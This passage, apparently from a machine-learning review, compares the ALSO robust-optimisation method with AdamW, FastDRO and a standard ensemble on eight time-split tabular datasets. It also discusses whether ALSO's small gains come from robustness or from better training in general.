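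In the tabular tests, ALSO gives each training example its own weight, so it does not use periods as groups. For example losses ℓᵢ and weights qᵢ that sum to 1, it looks for the worst case of

Σᵢ qᵢ ℓᵢ − λ Σᵢ qᵢ ln(n qᵢ).

The second term penalises departures from equal weights. For a fixed model, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ), so a smaller λ concentrates them on the examples with the highest losses. ALSO moves towards these weights gradually, as group DRO does with its group weights. It updates the network with a version of Adam that also uses the change in the gradient since the previous step.

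The next table compares ALSO with two other methods on the eight time-split datasets. These are AdamW, a common optimiser for standard training, and FastDRO, the label-free approach of Levy and colleagues. All three train the same type of network. The last column comes from Rubachev and colleagues, who averaged the predictions of several such networks after standard training.

| Dataset | AdamW | FastDRO | ALSO | Standard ensemble |
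|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ROC-AUC, higher is better* | | | | |
| Ecom Offers | 0.5810 | 0.5900 | 0.5976 | 0.5981 |
| Homesite Insurance | 0.9621 | 0.9614 | 0.9632 | 0.9629 |
| HomeCredit Default | 0.8579 | 0.8579 | 0.8585 | 0.8585 |
| *Prediction error, lower is better* | | | | |
| Weather | 1.5208 | 1.5184 | 1.4928 | 1.4953 |
| Cooking Time | 0.4813 | 0.4809 | 0.4806 | 0.4806 |
| Maps Routing | 0.1618 | 0.1620 | 0.1612 | 0.1612 |
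| Delivery ETA | 0.5519 | 0.5528 | 0.5513 | 0.5518 |
| Sberbank Housing | 0.2434 | 0.2458 | 0.2424 | 0.2381 |

ALSO beat AdamW on all eight datasets. With 15 runs per method, five of the gains are clearly larger than the noise, while those on HomeCredit Default, Delivery ETA and Sberbank Housing are not. Most of the gains are tiny in practical terms. The largest reduction in error was 1.8%, on Weather, and error on the other four regression datasets fell by less than 0.5%.

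ALSO's largest gain in ROC-AUC, on Ecom Offers, depends on a weak baseline. Rubachev and colleagues got 0.5957 from the same type of network with standard training, and against that score ALSO's lead falls from 0.0166 to 0.0019. Their simplest network, without special processing of numerical columns, reached 0.6015, which is higher than ALSO's score. On the other seven datasets, the two papers' baselines agree closely.

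Older DRO methods were less successful than ALSO. FastDRO beat AdamW on three of the eight datasets, tied on one and lost on four. DRAGO, Spectral Risk and RECOVER each beat AdamW on only one or two. Feoktistov and colleagues' comparison did not include group DRO with time periods as the groups.

DRO may have had a better chance in TabReD than in Wild-Time because TabReD's validation sets come from after the training period, so the search can favour settings that work on somewhat later data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) studies how much such choices matter by dividing the available dates between training and validation in different ways. Time-based splits can also change which method comes first. Rubachev and colleagues found that XGBoost's lead over neural networks shrank when they replaced random splits with splits by date.

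It is unclear whether ALSO's example weights caused the improvement, because ALSO differs from AdamW in both the weights and the way the network learns from its gradients. Feoktistov and colleagues ran AdamW with ALSO's settings and concluded that better tuning was not the cause. But the ensemble of standard networks, which has no robust objective, matches ALSO to four decimal places on three of the eight datasets and beats it by 1.8% on Sberbank Housing, although it requires training several networks.

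ALSO beat AdamW on all six datasets not split by date as well, with a 2.3% lower error on California Housing. Its gains on later data may therefore come from better training in general rather than from robustness to changes over time.
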